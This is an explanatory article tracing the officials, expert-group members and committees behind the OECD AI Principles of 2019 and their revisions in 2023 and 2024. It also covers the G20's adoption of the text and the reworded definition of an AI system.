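# Who drafted and revised the OECD AI Principles, 2019 to 2024

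## What the Principles are and who held the OECD posts behind them

The OECD AI Principles are ten non-binding standards for artificial intelligence (AI) that governments agreed through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries. Five concern everyone who builds, runs or uses AI systems, and five are advice to governments. All ten are in one legal instrument, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, OECD/LEGAL/0449), which also defines terms such as "AI system".

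The OECD Council, the governing body on which member governments sit, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, and the OECD considers it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. The Council has since changed the text twice, replacing the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023 and making wider revisions on 3 May 2024.

OECD instruments do not list individual authors. To identify the people who shaped the AI Principles, one has to begin with what each OECD body does to a draft and who held which office at the time.

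### What a Recommendation commits a government to

The OECD Convention of 1960 lets the Council adopt two kinds of act: Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as "a political commitment" to the principles it contains, and expects Adherents to do their best to put them into practice. An Adherent is an OECD member, or a non-member that has formally joined the Recommendation. Eight non-members had joined by December 2023 (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine), according to the OECD's (2024) five-year report to the Council.

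Members' only remaining legal duty is to examine whether the recommended measures are opportune, and they may conclude that the measures are not, according to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2010). Under the voting rule described in the same work, the Council acts by unanimity, but an abstention does not block a text. The text simply does not apply to the government that abstained, so governments that disagree usually abstain instead of voting against. The European Commission takes part in the OECD's work but has no vote on standards, according to an OECD brochure about the organisation.

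The table lists the ten headings of 2019, as the OECD gives them in its report to the Council, with a summary of each. Headings whose numbers begin with 1 are principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and those whose numbers begin with 2 are recommendations to governments.

| No. | Heading in 2019 | Gist |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI should benefit people and the planet |
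| 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | AI should respect human rights and treat people fairly |
| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand its results |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work safely, even under foreseeable misuse |
| 1.5 | Accountability | Those who build or run a system should answer for how it works |
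| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Put public money into research and encourage private money |
| 2.2 | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Widen access to data, computing power and know-how |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Allow controlled trials of new systems and adapt the rules |
| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Teach people the skills they need and support displaced workers |
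| 2.5 | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Work with other countries on technical standards and shared measurements |

Three of the ten (1.2, 2.2 and 2.3) have had longer wording since May 2024. The OECD calls all ten the "OECD AI Principles", although strictly only the first five are principles.

### How a draft reaches the Council

*Raising the bar*, an OECD brochure on its standards, says that member countries request a standard and committees of government delegates negotiate it until they reach consensus. For AI, the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, prepares the papers, and outside experts advise. The digital policy committee, made up of delegates from the member governments, then agrees on a draft, and the Council adopts it.

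Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who chaired the committee, gave the best description of the committee stage in an interview for *Inside the OECD* (Permanent Representation of Poland to the OECD, 2022). The chair and the Secretariat post documents on the OECD's internal document system as early as they can, so that governments have time to form a view. After governments send comments, the chair and the Secretariat work out possible compromises and test them with the Bureau, the small group of delegates that steers the committee. Meanwhile, they talk separately to the countries that have raised concerns, hoping to win them over before the meeting. For a Recommendation, the committee often meets jointly with the working party that handles the subject.

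On this account, much of the bargaining over wording happens before delegates meet, and the Secretariat is present for all of it. Iida says that, beyond logistics, the Secretariat "most importantly" integrates the views of different countries so that they can reach consensus. This amounts to drafting, even if it is not called that. It leaves few public traces because the committee receives the compromise wording as a proposal and issues it as its own text.

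The experts have less formal standing. Under the OECD's terms of reference for its current expert network, they are unpaid volunteers who make no official decisions and issue no official guidance. Governments nominate them, as do four recognised groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The Secretariat may invite more, and it selects each expert group's co-chairs in consultation with member countries. If a group cannot agree, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in its reports, as long as it stays neutral about the disagreement. These rules apply to the network that first met in 2020, and the expert group of 2018–19 may have worked more loosely.

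The dates of the three versions give some idea of where the wording was settled. The committee's date for the 2024 revision comes from *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Council of the EU note to the member states' ambassadors.

| Version | Committee approved the draft | Council adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 14–15 March 2019, special meeting | 22 May 2019, meeting of ministers |
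| New definition of an AI system | 16 October 2023, joint session with the working party | 8 November 2023 |
| Wider revision | 4 April 2024 | 3 May 2024, meeting of ministers |

The Council acted on the 2019 draft after nearly ten weeks, and on the two later drafts after 23 and 29 days. In April 2024, two weeks before the OECD ministers met, the European Commission sent the revised text to the EU's member governments and asked them to approve the EU's adherence to it as it stood, so it evidently expected no further changes. Only the Council can formally adopt or revise a Recommendation, but in practice the committee seems to be the last body to debate the wording.

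### Two groups called AIGO, and a committee that changed its name

The OECD's report to the Council uses the abbreviation AIGO for two different bodies, two pages apart. The first is the group of outside experts whose final paper fed into the 2019 draft. The second is the group of government delegates who received a questionnaire in December 2023.

The earlier AIGO was the informal expert group of 2018–19, which the committee agreed in May 2018 to create. Its more than 50 members came from governments, companies, universities, unions and civil society, and they worked out the scope of the first principles. The later AIGO is the Working Party on AI Governance, a formal OECD body that the committee created in 2022. Its members are mainly national officials in charge of AI policy, according to the OECD's page on the working party, although the business, union, civil society and technical groups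 also take part.

The two are linked indirectly. In July 2019, after the first text was adopted, the committee agreed to set up a standing network of experts. One part of that network, a group on national AI policies, ran from February 2020 to March 2022, and the committee turned this group into the working party. Slides that the OECD (2022) showed at a roundtable on 22 March 2022 already included the new arrangement, with "1 formal working party, 3 expert groups" in support. Since May 2024 the Recommendation has named the working party as the channel for the committee's work on AI.

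The committee has been the same body throughout, under different names. A Council resolution of 1 April 1982 set it up as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. By the time of the first AI text it was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), and in 2024 it became the Digital Policy Committee (DPC). The OECD now also uses the newest name for earlier years, so the background note to the Recommendation says the "DPC" agreed to form an expert group in 2018.

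### The Secretariat staff

| Person | Post | Dates on record |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Wyckoff | Director for Science, Technology and Innovation | July 2009 to July 2023 |
| Jerry Sheehan | Director for Science, Technology and Innovation | In post on 4 April 2024 |
| Karine Perset | Head of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory | In post on 4 April 2024 |
| Nobuhisa Nishigata | Economist and policy analyst on AI | 2017 to 2021 |
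| Wonki Min | Chair of the digital policy committee and of the expert group | During the expert group's work, 2018–19 |
| Yoichi Iida | Chair of the digital policy committee | Elected November 2019; in the chair in June 2024 |
| Juraj Čorba | Chair of the Working Party on AI Governance | Starting date not established |

Andrew Wyckoff, an American economist, ran the directorate that serves the committee. According to his CV, Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, the directorate had 200 staff and a budget of 20 million euros a year, and supported six committees and eleven working parties. He had earlier headed the OECD's Information, Computer and Communications Policy Division, from 2005 to 2008. Before that, he managed a technology programme for a year at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and was there when Congress closed the office. After leaving the OECD in July 2023, he took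 fellowships at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and at the European University Institute.

Wyckoff was therefore the senior official responsible when the Secretariat supported the first text, and he left before the committee approved either revision. His CV covers his management of the directorate but not the AI Principles, so it is not evidence that he drafted any of them. He had a staff of 200, so it would be a little surprising if he had written much of the wording himself.

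His successor was Jerry Sheehan, who is listed as director on the slides of *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD* (Sheehan and Perset, 2024). The slides are dated 4 April 2024, the day the committee approved the 2024 revision, so Sheehan was director at the time of the second revision. They do not show who was director in October and November 2023, when the committee and then the Council approved the new definition.

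Sources differ on the title of Karine Perset, Sheehan's co-presenter that day. In April 2024 she was head of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the OECD's online hub for AI policy, which was then part of the directorate's digital economy policy division. A year later, the biography in SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025), written for a Singapore conference on AI, listed her as acting head of a division for AI and emerging digital technologies, while the line above it still gave the Observatory post. Her official profile, the OECD's *Karine Perset*, is undated and lists her as deputy head of that division. All these titles could be correct if she filled a vacancy temporarily and kept the Observatory post throughout. References to her as "head of division" are probably missing the word "acting".

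Earlier in her career, Perset was counsellor to the directorate's director and advised the committee through which governments take part in ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. Her profile credits her with overseeing analysis and tools in line with the Principles, which is work on implementing them rather than drafting them.

Nobuhisa Nishigata, a Japanese official at the OECD from 2017 to 2021, is the firmest case of a named staff member who says he worked on the 2019 text. The short résumé that opens his slides, *Greetings from Hosting Government*, lists "the scoping process and the development of the OECD AI Principles" among his tasks there. This is his own description, and he does not say which passages he worked on, but it is more direct evidence of involvement than the directors' titles, which do not by themselves show who worked on the text.

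Other officials in the same directorate, including Audrey Plonk, Dirk Pilat, Anne Carblanc and Luis Aranda, worked on digital policy. The Recommendation names no staff, and the OECD's list of expert group participants omits the Secretariat, so neither document shows whether any of the four had a part in the Principles.

### The committee's chairs

The OECD lists Wonki Min, a vice-minister from South Korea, as chair of both the expert group and the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which received the experts' proposal and turned it into a draft Recommendation. Having the same chair at the same time must have made the handover easier, but it also made the two stages less independent of each other than a diagram of the procedure would suggest.

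Min was already a senior telecommunications diplomat when he began this work. He had chaired the Council and the 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. According to his ITIF biography, *Wonki Min*, he led the work on South Korea's national AI strategy as vice-minister of science and ICT. He was later the country's ambassador for science, technology and innovation and president of SUNY Korea, and he now teaches at KAIST, a Korean research university.

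In November 2019, six months after the Council adopted the first text, the committee elected Yoichi Iida to succeed him, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's biography, *Yoichi Iida*. Iida is an official of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and is not the Japanese cyber director of the same name. From 1991 to 1993 he worked in the Secretariat division that served the committee. In the interview for the Polish delegation, he called the chairmanship a "dream come true".

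In 2019 he chaired the G20's Digital Economy Task Force and led the discussion towards the G20 AI Principles, which were based on the OECD's. This helped to spread the OECD's 2019 text, but there is no sign that he held an OECD post while others were writing it.

He was almost certainly chair during both revisions. He spoke as chair in the 2022 interview, and the opening slide of his June 2024 talk, *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024), still gave him that title. Nothing suggests a break between those dates, but that he was chair in October 2023 is an inference from the years on either side. In 2023 he also chaired the G7 working group behind the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit*, on a session in June 2025, still lists him as chair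 a year after the second revision.

### The working party's chair

Juraj Čorba, a Slovak lawyer, chairs the Working Party on AI Governance. He has worked on AI at Slovakia's ministry for informatisation since 2021, according to ITAPA's *Juraj Čorba*, and used to represent his country before the EU courts. The OECD's speaker biography, *Juraj Čorba*, adds that he led Slovakia's expert-level negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Both texts adopted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system, so he dealt with that definition in more than one forum.

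It is less clear when he became chair. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba*, an older, undated profile written while he was still negotiating the AI Act, describes him as a member of the working party, not its chair. He must have taken over later, possibly after the October 2023 joint session on the definition. The OECD's description of the working party does not name a chair, and it remains unclear who led it in 2022 and 2023. Nishigata, by then back in Tokyo at the same ministry as Iida, was one of its vice-chairs in 2023.

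## The expert group of 2018–19 and the adoption of the first text

### Japan's push, 2016 to 2018

The idea of international principles for AI reached the OECD through the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communication technology in Takamatsu, where it proposed that they discuss shared guidelines for AI research and development and handed out eight draft principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Makiko Yamada, the official in charge of that discussion, later compared Japan's list with the OECD's finished text and called it "not bad for the first trial", according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

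The OECD's headings include transparency, security, safety and accountability from Japan's list, and the body of one principle covers privacy. The adopted text does not name user assistance or controllability. Japan's list had no item on inclusive growth, fairness or jobs, which take up much of the adopted text.

The OECD held a forum on AI in November 2016 and a conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in October 2017. Japan's communications ministry supported the conference, which, by Yamada's account, drew more than 300 experts and policymakers to Paris. That December the ministry and the OECD ran a panel in Geneva on the foundations of AI policy (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018). Karine Perset of the Secretariat said the OECD's events led to a "pretty broad consensus" on the need for high-level principles. Her director, Jerry Sheehan, told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT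 that the work had begun "with a good push from Japan".

Japanese officials claim that Japan contributed somewhat more than a push. A timeline by Iida (2025), in *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*, presents three Japanese documents as inputs to the OECD's work, namely draft guidelines on developing AI (July 2017), draft principles on using it (August 2018) and the Cabinet Office's social principles for human-centred AI (March 2019). The two drafts came out before the OECD's experts first met, but the Cabinet Office's principles came out after their last meeting, in the same month that the digital policy committee approved its own draft. The Cabinet Office's principles can hardly have shaped the experts' paper unless the two Japanese professors in the group brought earlier versions.

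In May 2018 the committee agreed to form the expert group, aiming to draft a Recommendation in 2019. The legal form may not have been fully settled. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides for a meeting of parliamentarians that October, still had a question mark after the words "OECD Council Recommendation on AI".

### Who sat in the expert group

The OECD lists 55 members. Member governments and the OECD's four advisory groups nominated most of them, and the Secretariat invited the rest.

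| Category | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National delegations | 31, from 23 countries | Wonki Min (South Korea, chair), Adam Murray (United States) |
| European Commission | 2 | Irina Orssich, Jean-Yves Roger |
| Business | 4 | Carolyn Nguyen (Microsoft), Barry O'Brien (IBM) |
| Trade unions | 2 | Anna Byhovskaya, Christina Colclough |
| Civil society | 2 | Marc Rotenberg, Suso Baleato |
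| Technical community | 1 | Konstantinos Karachalios (IEEE, the engineers' association) |
| Invited experts | 13 | Jack Clark (OpenAI), Verity Harding (DeepMind) |

Governments and the Commission thus held 33 seats, or 60 per cent, though not all of these members were officials. Japan nominated two university professors, Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano. New Zealand nominated a university lecturer, and Slovenia nominated the AI researcher Marko Grobelnik.

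Nine members of the group came from industry, counting the four in business seats and five invited experts who worked for companies or AI laboratories. Of these five, Clark was OpenAI's policy director, Harding co-led DeepMind's ethics unit, and the others came from Element AI, Cosmo Tech and Telekom Innovation Laboratories Israel. Civil society had four members, counting two invited experts, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum and Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative, and the unions had two. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by the unions' advisory committee (TUAC), mentions "a handful of invited experts", but they made up almost a quarter of the group, and Secretariat staff had chosen them.

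Three countries outside the OECD had seats in the group: Russia (two), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (one each). None of the three adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. The six non-members that did adopt it had no seats, and neither did 16 of the OECD's 36 members, including Italy and Spain. Those 16 governments probably had their first chance to argue over the wording in the committee.

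The list shows little about most of the 55 members beyond their membership. It also names 17 further contributors, including Wael Diab, who chaired the AI committee of the standards body ISO. It does not include Nguyen Anh Tuan, whom the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The first MIT AI Policy Congress* describes as an active member. The institute was describing its own director, so the OECD's list is the more reliable source.

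### Two subgroups and four meetings

The four people who moderated the subgroups have the best-documented individual roles. Grobelnik and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, ran the subgroup on what AI is. Jim Kurose and Nozha Boujemaa ran the one on the AI system lifecycle, the stages from design to retirement. Kurose was an assistant director at the US National Science Foundation and handled AI at the White House science office. Boujemaa was a research director at INRIA, France's national institute for computer science.

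The full group first met in Paris on 24–25 September 2018 and met there again in November. The third meeting was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* gives its dates as 15–17 January, while the Michael Dukakis Institute describes a two-day meeting alongside a policy congress. The difference may come from a half-day machine learning class that Hal Abelson, an MIT computer scientist, gave the experts. Many of them evidently knew more about policy than about the technology.

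The UAE's AI ministry hosted the group's final session in Dubai, at the World Government Summit of February 2019. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* dates the session to 7–9 February and gives its purpose as completing discussion of a framework of principles. MIT and the ministry, the two outside hosts, both had people in the group: Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle from MIT, and Cyrus Hodes, an adviser to the UAE's minister for AI.

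### What the experts supplied and what the delegates did with it

The OECD (2019) published the group's work as *Scoping the OECD AI principles* on 15 November 2019, almost six months after the Council adopted the Recommendation. The paper's two main results are a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle. These match the two subgroups, and both subjects are among the five terms the Recommendation defines.

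The 2019 definition of the AI lifecycle has four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. Most of the Recommendation's principles apply to "AI actors", which it defines as the people and organisations that play an active role in the lifecycle. A hospital that runs a diagnostic system therefore has responsibilities alongside the company that built it. Nguyen, the Microsoft member, singled this out at the Internet Governance Forum as what was "really unique" about the process. If any passages can be attributed to individual experts, it is probably these, and the four moderators are the most likely authors, but the OECD does not credit any of them with particular words.

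It is harder to say where the ten principles and recommendations came from. Perset and Nishigata's slides, dated about two weeks after the first meeting, divide the planned principles into three parts:

| Planned part, October 2018 | Examples on the slides | Likely place in the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Inclusive growth, well-being, human values, transparency, explainability, accountability | Section 1, mostly as headings |
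| Operational principles | Design, development and operation of AI | Lifecycle definition and principle 1.4 |
| Principles for policy frameworks | Dialogue, innovation, access to data, international co-operation | Section 2 |

Most of the themes of Section 1 had therefore been proposed very early. The experts may have agreed on them at their first meeting, but it seems at least as likely that the Secretariat brought a list. The separate operational part later disappeared. Its content seems to have gone into principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, under which, in the 2019 text, AI actors were to keep systems traceable and manage risk at every phase of the lifecycle. It is not clear whether the experts or the delegates merged the parts.

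The OECD's descriptions of the handover differ in emphasis. Its *Overview and agenda* (2020) says the experts' proposal "formed the basis" for the Principles. The background note to the Recommendation attributes the draft to the committee, which drew on the experts' final document and consulted other OECD bodies. The two accounts are compatible if the experts supplied the substance and the delegates settled the text. But no draft from between those stages seems to be public, so a given phrase in the Principles cannot be attributed to the delegates.

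The authorship of the legal frame is easier to infer. The Secretariat and the delegates probably wrote the preamble, which cites eight earlier OECD instruments, and the closing clauses, which instruct the committee to monitor implementation and report to the Council within five years. A group convened to scope principles had little reason to write these parts.

Less than five weeks separated the end of the Dubai meeting from the committee's special session of 14–15 March 2019, so a complete rewrite seems unlikely unless delegates had begun drafting earlier. They may have done so, since Min chaired both bodies.

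The unions' demands also help show what the process kept. TUAC set them out after the first meeting, building on priorities it had published in November 2017.

| TUAC's demand in 2018 | Wording or closest provision in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Humans in command, with a right to an explanation | "Capacity for human determination" as one example of a safeguard; information that lets people challenge harmful outcomes |
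| Funded transition strategies for workers | A "fair transition", with training and support for displaced workers, but no funding commitment |
| Fairer outcomes through collective bargaining | "Social dialogue" and respect for internationally recognised labour rights |
| Audits against bias and security risks | Continuous risk management covering bias, safety, privacy and digital security |
| Compulsory simulation and validation in testing | Governments should "consider" controlled environments for trials |

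The Recommendation covers nearly every subject the unions raised, usually in softer terms. This does not prove that Byhovskaya or Colclough secured the wording, since several governments may have wanted the same things. The adopted text stopped short of the unions' firmer requests, as it does not mention collective bargaining or make testing compulsory.

Dixon attended the committee's session and gave the most vivid account of the approval. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, Dixon (2019) wrote that delegates adopted the text at about four in the afternoon on Friday 15 March. Her title described the text as final two months before the Council acted. She thanked Min, Andrew Wyckoff and Anne Carblanc of the Secretariat for their leadership, along with the OECD's AI team. This is good evidence that Carblanc helped steer the work, but not that she drafted the text. Audrey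 Plonk, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division by November 2019, claimed more for her staff, telling the Internet Governance Forum, "Our division developed the AI principles", without naming anyone.

### Adoption on 22 May 2019, and what people made of the text

The Council adopted the Recommendation at its annual meeting of ministers in Paris. All 36 members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the announcement reproduced in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD, so later lists of non-member Adherents omit them.

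Members of the expert group were mostly pleased. Dixon called the final version "strong" and praised its protections for human rights and privacy. Nguyen thought the process had shown what each kind of participant could contribute. Murray, the US State Department's member, was a little less enthusiastic. In *The OECD Network of Experts on AI*, Murray (2020) called the adoption a "watershed moment" but wrote that "in a sense, that was the easy part", with the harder work of implementation still to come. All three had worked on the text for months, and Murray was by then chairing the successor network, so their approval counts for less than an outsider's would.

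One objection was that the text was too weak to matter. Jay Modrall, a competition lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, responded to it in Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He granted that such initiatives are mostly general and "in any case non-binding", and that people understandably pay them little attention. He still thought it a mistake to ignore them, because they reflect political pressure and because principles such as transparency and accountability can easily become law. His reply is reasonable as a forecast about legislation, but it does not make the 2019 text any stronger, and Murray partly concedes that weakness in the remark about the easy part.

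Perset, of the OECD Secretariat, told the Internet Governance Forum that regions such as Africa "have not been closely involved in the process yet". The membership list included national delegations from 23 countries. None was African, and Mexico was the only one from Latin America. Perset proposed outreach to address the gap and pointed to the G20 as the way to a broader common framework.

### How the G20 took up the text

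Japan, whose government had first proposed AI principles, held the G20 presidency in 2019 and so could take the OECD's version to a wider group within weeks. The G20's Digital Economy Task Force, with Yoichi Iida as co-chair, prepared the language for the ministers' statement and the leaders' declaration, according to his biography on the Global Partnership on AI's website. His role was therefore to win agreement to an existing text.

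When G20 trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 June, The Japan Times (2019) reported that attention was on whether they could agree on the OECD's guidelines, since China and Russia had not signed them. The ministers agreed on a statement that committed the G20 to a human-centred approach guided by "G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI", which were attached as a non-binding annex (G20, 2019). Iida (2019) noted in *Ｇ２０茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合および大阪サミットの結果について* that this was the first time the G20 had agreed on AI principles. Leaders welcomed the principles at the Osaka summit on 28–29 June.

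Five months later Perset described the G20's principles as "similar" to the OECD's, and Iida, who was chairing, corrected her, saying "actually, they are identical". He was right about the wording of the ten items, apart from American spelling and one or two hyphens. But "similar" better describes the G20 annex as a whole, because it omits the preamble, all five definitions, and the OECD's arrangements for monitoring and reporting. Without the definitions, it uses the terms "AI actors" and "AI system lifecycle" without explaining them.

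The G20 also gave the five principles more weight than the five recommendations to governments. In the opening line of the annex, it "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, whereas the OECD recommends that its Adherents implement both. The weaker verb may have been needed to get every member to agree, though that is a guess. The ministers' statement added its own emphasis on small firms, skills and the inclusion of developing countries. According to Iida, developing countries had raised fears at Tsukuba about lost jobs and widening inequality.

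China's assent mattered chiefly because the principles would otherwise have left out one of the main places where companies were building AI. Perset and Nishigata's slides of 2018 had listed China with the United States and the EU as a leading destination for private investment in AI start-ups. Thirteen of the G20's 19 member countries had already adopted the Recommendation in May. The other six were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and of these only Russia had had seats in the expert group. China now accepted the text word for word, including the line that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", although it had had no seat in the group that scoped it.

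The annex was non-binding, so China's assent did not oblige it to change anything. A press report on the May adoption, *America and its economic allies have announced five “democratic” principles for AI*, had already contrasted the principles with China's use of face recognition to watch ethnic minorities. Robert Strayer, a US deputy assistant secretary of state, made the same contrast at the Internet Governance Forum that November. He complimented Japan on the G20 principles and cited China's use of facial recognition and its prison camps as the path that "does not follow our shared values".

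## The November 2023 revision of the definition of an AI system

Governments reopened the definition of an AI system before any other part of the 2019 text. The Recommendation's ten principles and recommendations apply only to systems that meet that definition.

### Where the 2019 wording came from

The 2019 definition condenses an idea from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the definition's origin. The textbook describes an "agent", which perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as a car's engine. An "agent function" maps what the agent has perceived to an action. In its scoping paper, the 2018–19 expert group adopted this scheme, named Russell and Norvig as the basis, and called the mapping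 "AI operational logic".

The experts' definition was longer than the Council's. It also described three steps, in which a system perceives an environment, abstracts its perceptions into models, and uses the models to work out options. The Council's Recommendation left out these steps. It also required the objectives to be "human-defined", whereas the experts wrote only of a given set of objectives. Either the delegates or the Secretariat probably added "human-defined", and governments removed it in 2023.

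### What changed, phrase by phrase

Each column of the table, read downwards after the words "An AI system is", gives one version of the definition.

| Part | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system that can," | "a machine-based system that," |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives," | "for explicit or implicit objectives," |
| Operation | "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
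| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments." | "that can influence physical or virtual environments." |
| Variation | "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy." | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." |

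The OECD gave its reasons for the revision in a post on its AI website, *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*. It cited a scientific consensus that an AI system's objectives can be explicit, where a developer programs them directly, or implicit, where they are contained in human-written rules or the system can learn new objectives.

*Lineage Entries*, a set of signed commentaries on legal definitions of AI by Custis, Walker and colleagues, contains opposing views on the removal of "human-defined". Christine Custis, a computer scientist, finds the old phrase too narrow now that developers use AI models to help train other models under human-written principles. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the new wording leaves out the people who build AI and gives the technology a "mystique" that feeds hype. The explanatory memorandum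 partly addresses her objection by stating that an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who began its development. But the memorandum is not part of the Recommendation, so a legislature can copy the definition without including that statement.

The other changes were less contentious:

- **"Infers, from the input it receives"** draws attention to input, which can be rules or data and can come from people or machines.
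- **"Content"** makes clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. The OECD concedes that content is technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the word clarifies the scope without widening it.
- **"Physical"** replaced "real" because the old contrast implied that virtual environments are not real. It also matched the language of other international processes.
- **"Adaptiveness"** covers systems that go on changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

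The OECD also reworded the last sentence because "operate with varying levels" could suggest a single system whose autonomy rises and falls. It gave no separate reason for moving "can", but with that change a system seems to count as AI even if nobody acts on its output.

### Five sessions in Paris and a draft law in Brussels

While preparing the committee's five-year report to the Council, member countries decided to update the definition urgently, before the rest of the text. The OECD said it wanted to keep the definition technically accurate, particularly on generative AI, and align it with rules under discussion elsewhere, "including in the European Union and Japan".

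| Date | At the OECD | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2022 | First of five sessions on the definition | |
| December 2022 | | Governments' draft of the AI Act uses "infers how to achieve" objectives |
| 3 March 2023 | | Parliament's draft has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" |
| 6 October 2023 | Fifth session | |
| 16 October 2023 | Committee and working party jointly approve the new wording | |
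| 8 November 2023 | Council adopts it | |
| 9 December 2023 | | Negotiators announce a provisional deal on the AI Act |
| 15 December 2023 | Approval of the explanatory memorandum | |
| 5 March 2024 | Publication of the memorandum | |

The first session took place three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot cannot have prompted the discussion, although it must have influenced it later.

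Much of the new wording appeared in EU drafts before the OECD adopted it. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a law firm summary, quotes the Council's version, which uses the verb "infers". Parliament's version, quoted in Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*, differs from the OECD's 2019 text in two places that the OECD later changed. At the time, however, people described Parliament's version as a move towards the OECD definition. Several political groups and industry bodies had asked for that alignment, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* adds that conservatives preferred the narrower OECD approach, while left-of-centre members had wanted a broader definition.

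An unsigned article, *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, offers a way to reconcile this. It reports that members of Parliament knew the OECD was revising its text and tried to anticipate the result, that the EU institutions later suspended their talks on the definition until the OECD had finished, and that EU policymakers had the OECD's wording from mid-October, before the Council adopted it. The article is a weak source, but the dates fit. The European Commission and many of the same governments took part in both negotiations, so drafts could easily have passed in either direction. Sun and colleagues call the relationship a "bidirectional feedback loop". It is less clear what the OECD's text had to match in Japan, because the post does not name a Japanese law or guideline.

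Weeks after the OECD settled its wording, EU negotiators reached a deal in December that aligned the AI Act's definition with the new text, as eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* reported. The OECD approved its explanation of the definition six days after the deal.

The OECD's background note names no individuals for this revision, and personal names appear only in connection with the explanatory post. The Living Library, a website that reprinted the post's opening, credits the post to Russell, co-author of the textbook behind the 2019 definition. The Digital Government Hub, an online catalogue, lists the post, as OECD (2023), on the author page of Karine Perset of the Secretariat. Neither listing names Marko Grobelnik, who might be expected as a third signatory because he had co-moderated the expert group's work on what AI is. Russell and Perset are thus credited with explaining the revision in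 public, which makes it likely that they took part in the discussions but does not show that either of them chose the words.

### Three systems under both wordings

Suppose engineers build a driving system from hand-written rules, including one that makes the car stop at a red light. It qualifies as an AI system under the 2019 wording because it makes decisions that influence a real environment and people chose its goals. The rule is meant to make the car obey the law and avoid crashes, but nothing in the software represents that purpose. The memorandum, as excerpted in OECD's *What is AI*, covers this case by recognising objectives that are implicit in rules.

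A large language model is harder to fit to the 2019 wording. Its developers defined one objective, predicting the next word, and its text can be considered a series of predictions. But much of what it does for users comes from imitating human writing and from further training on people's feedback. The OECD accepts that in such cases the engineers may not know what objectives the data contain. Under the 2023 wording, the model's objectives can be implicit in the training data, and its output is clearly "content". "Adaptiveness" matters less, since a model's parameters usually stay fixed after release.

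A music recommender system fits the 2019 definition because recommendations are on its list of outputs. But the 2019 text did not account for the possibility that the system may keep learning what each listener likes. Its objectives are then not fully known in advance, and it may behave differently months after a regulator approves it. The memorandum describes this as highly significant for regulation. Vouching for an adaptive system means vouching for all its future versions, whatever data they process, which is much harder than testing a fixed system. The OECD suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process to catch bias that develops later.

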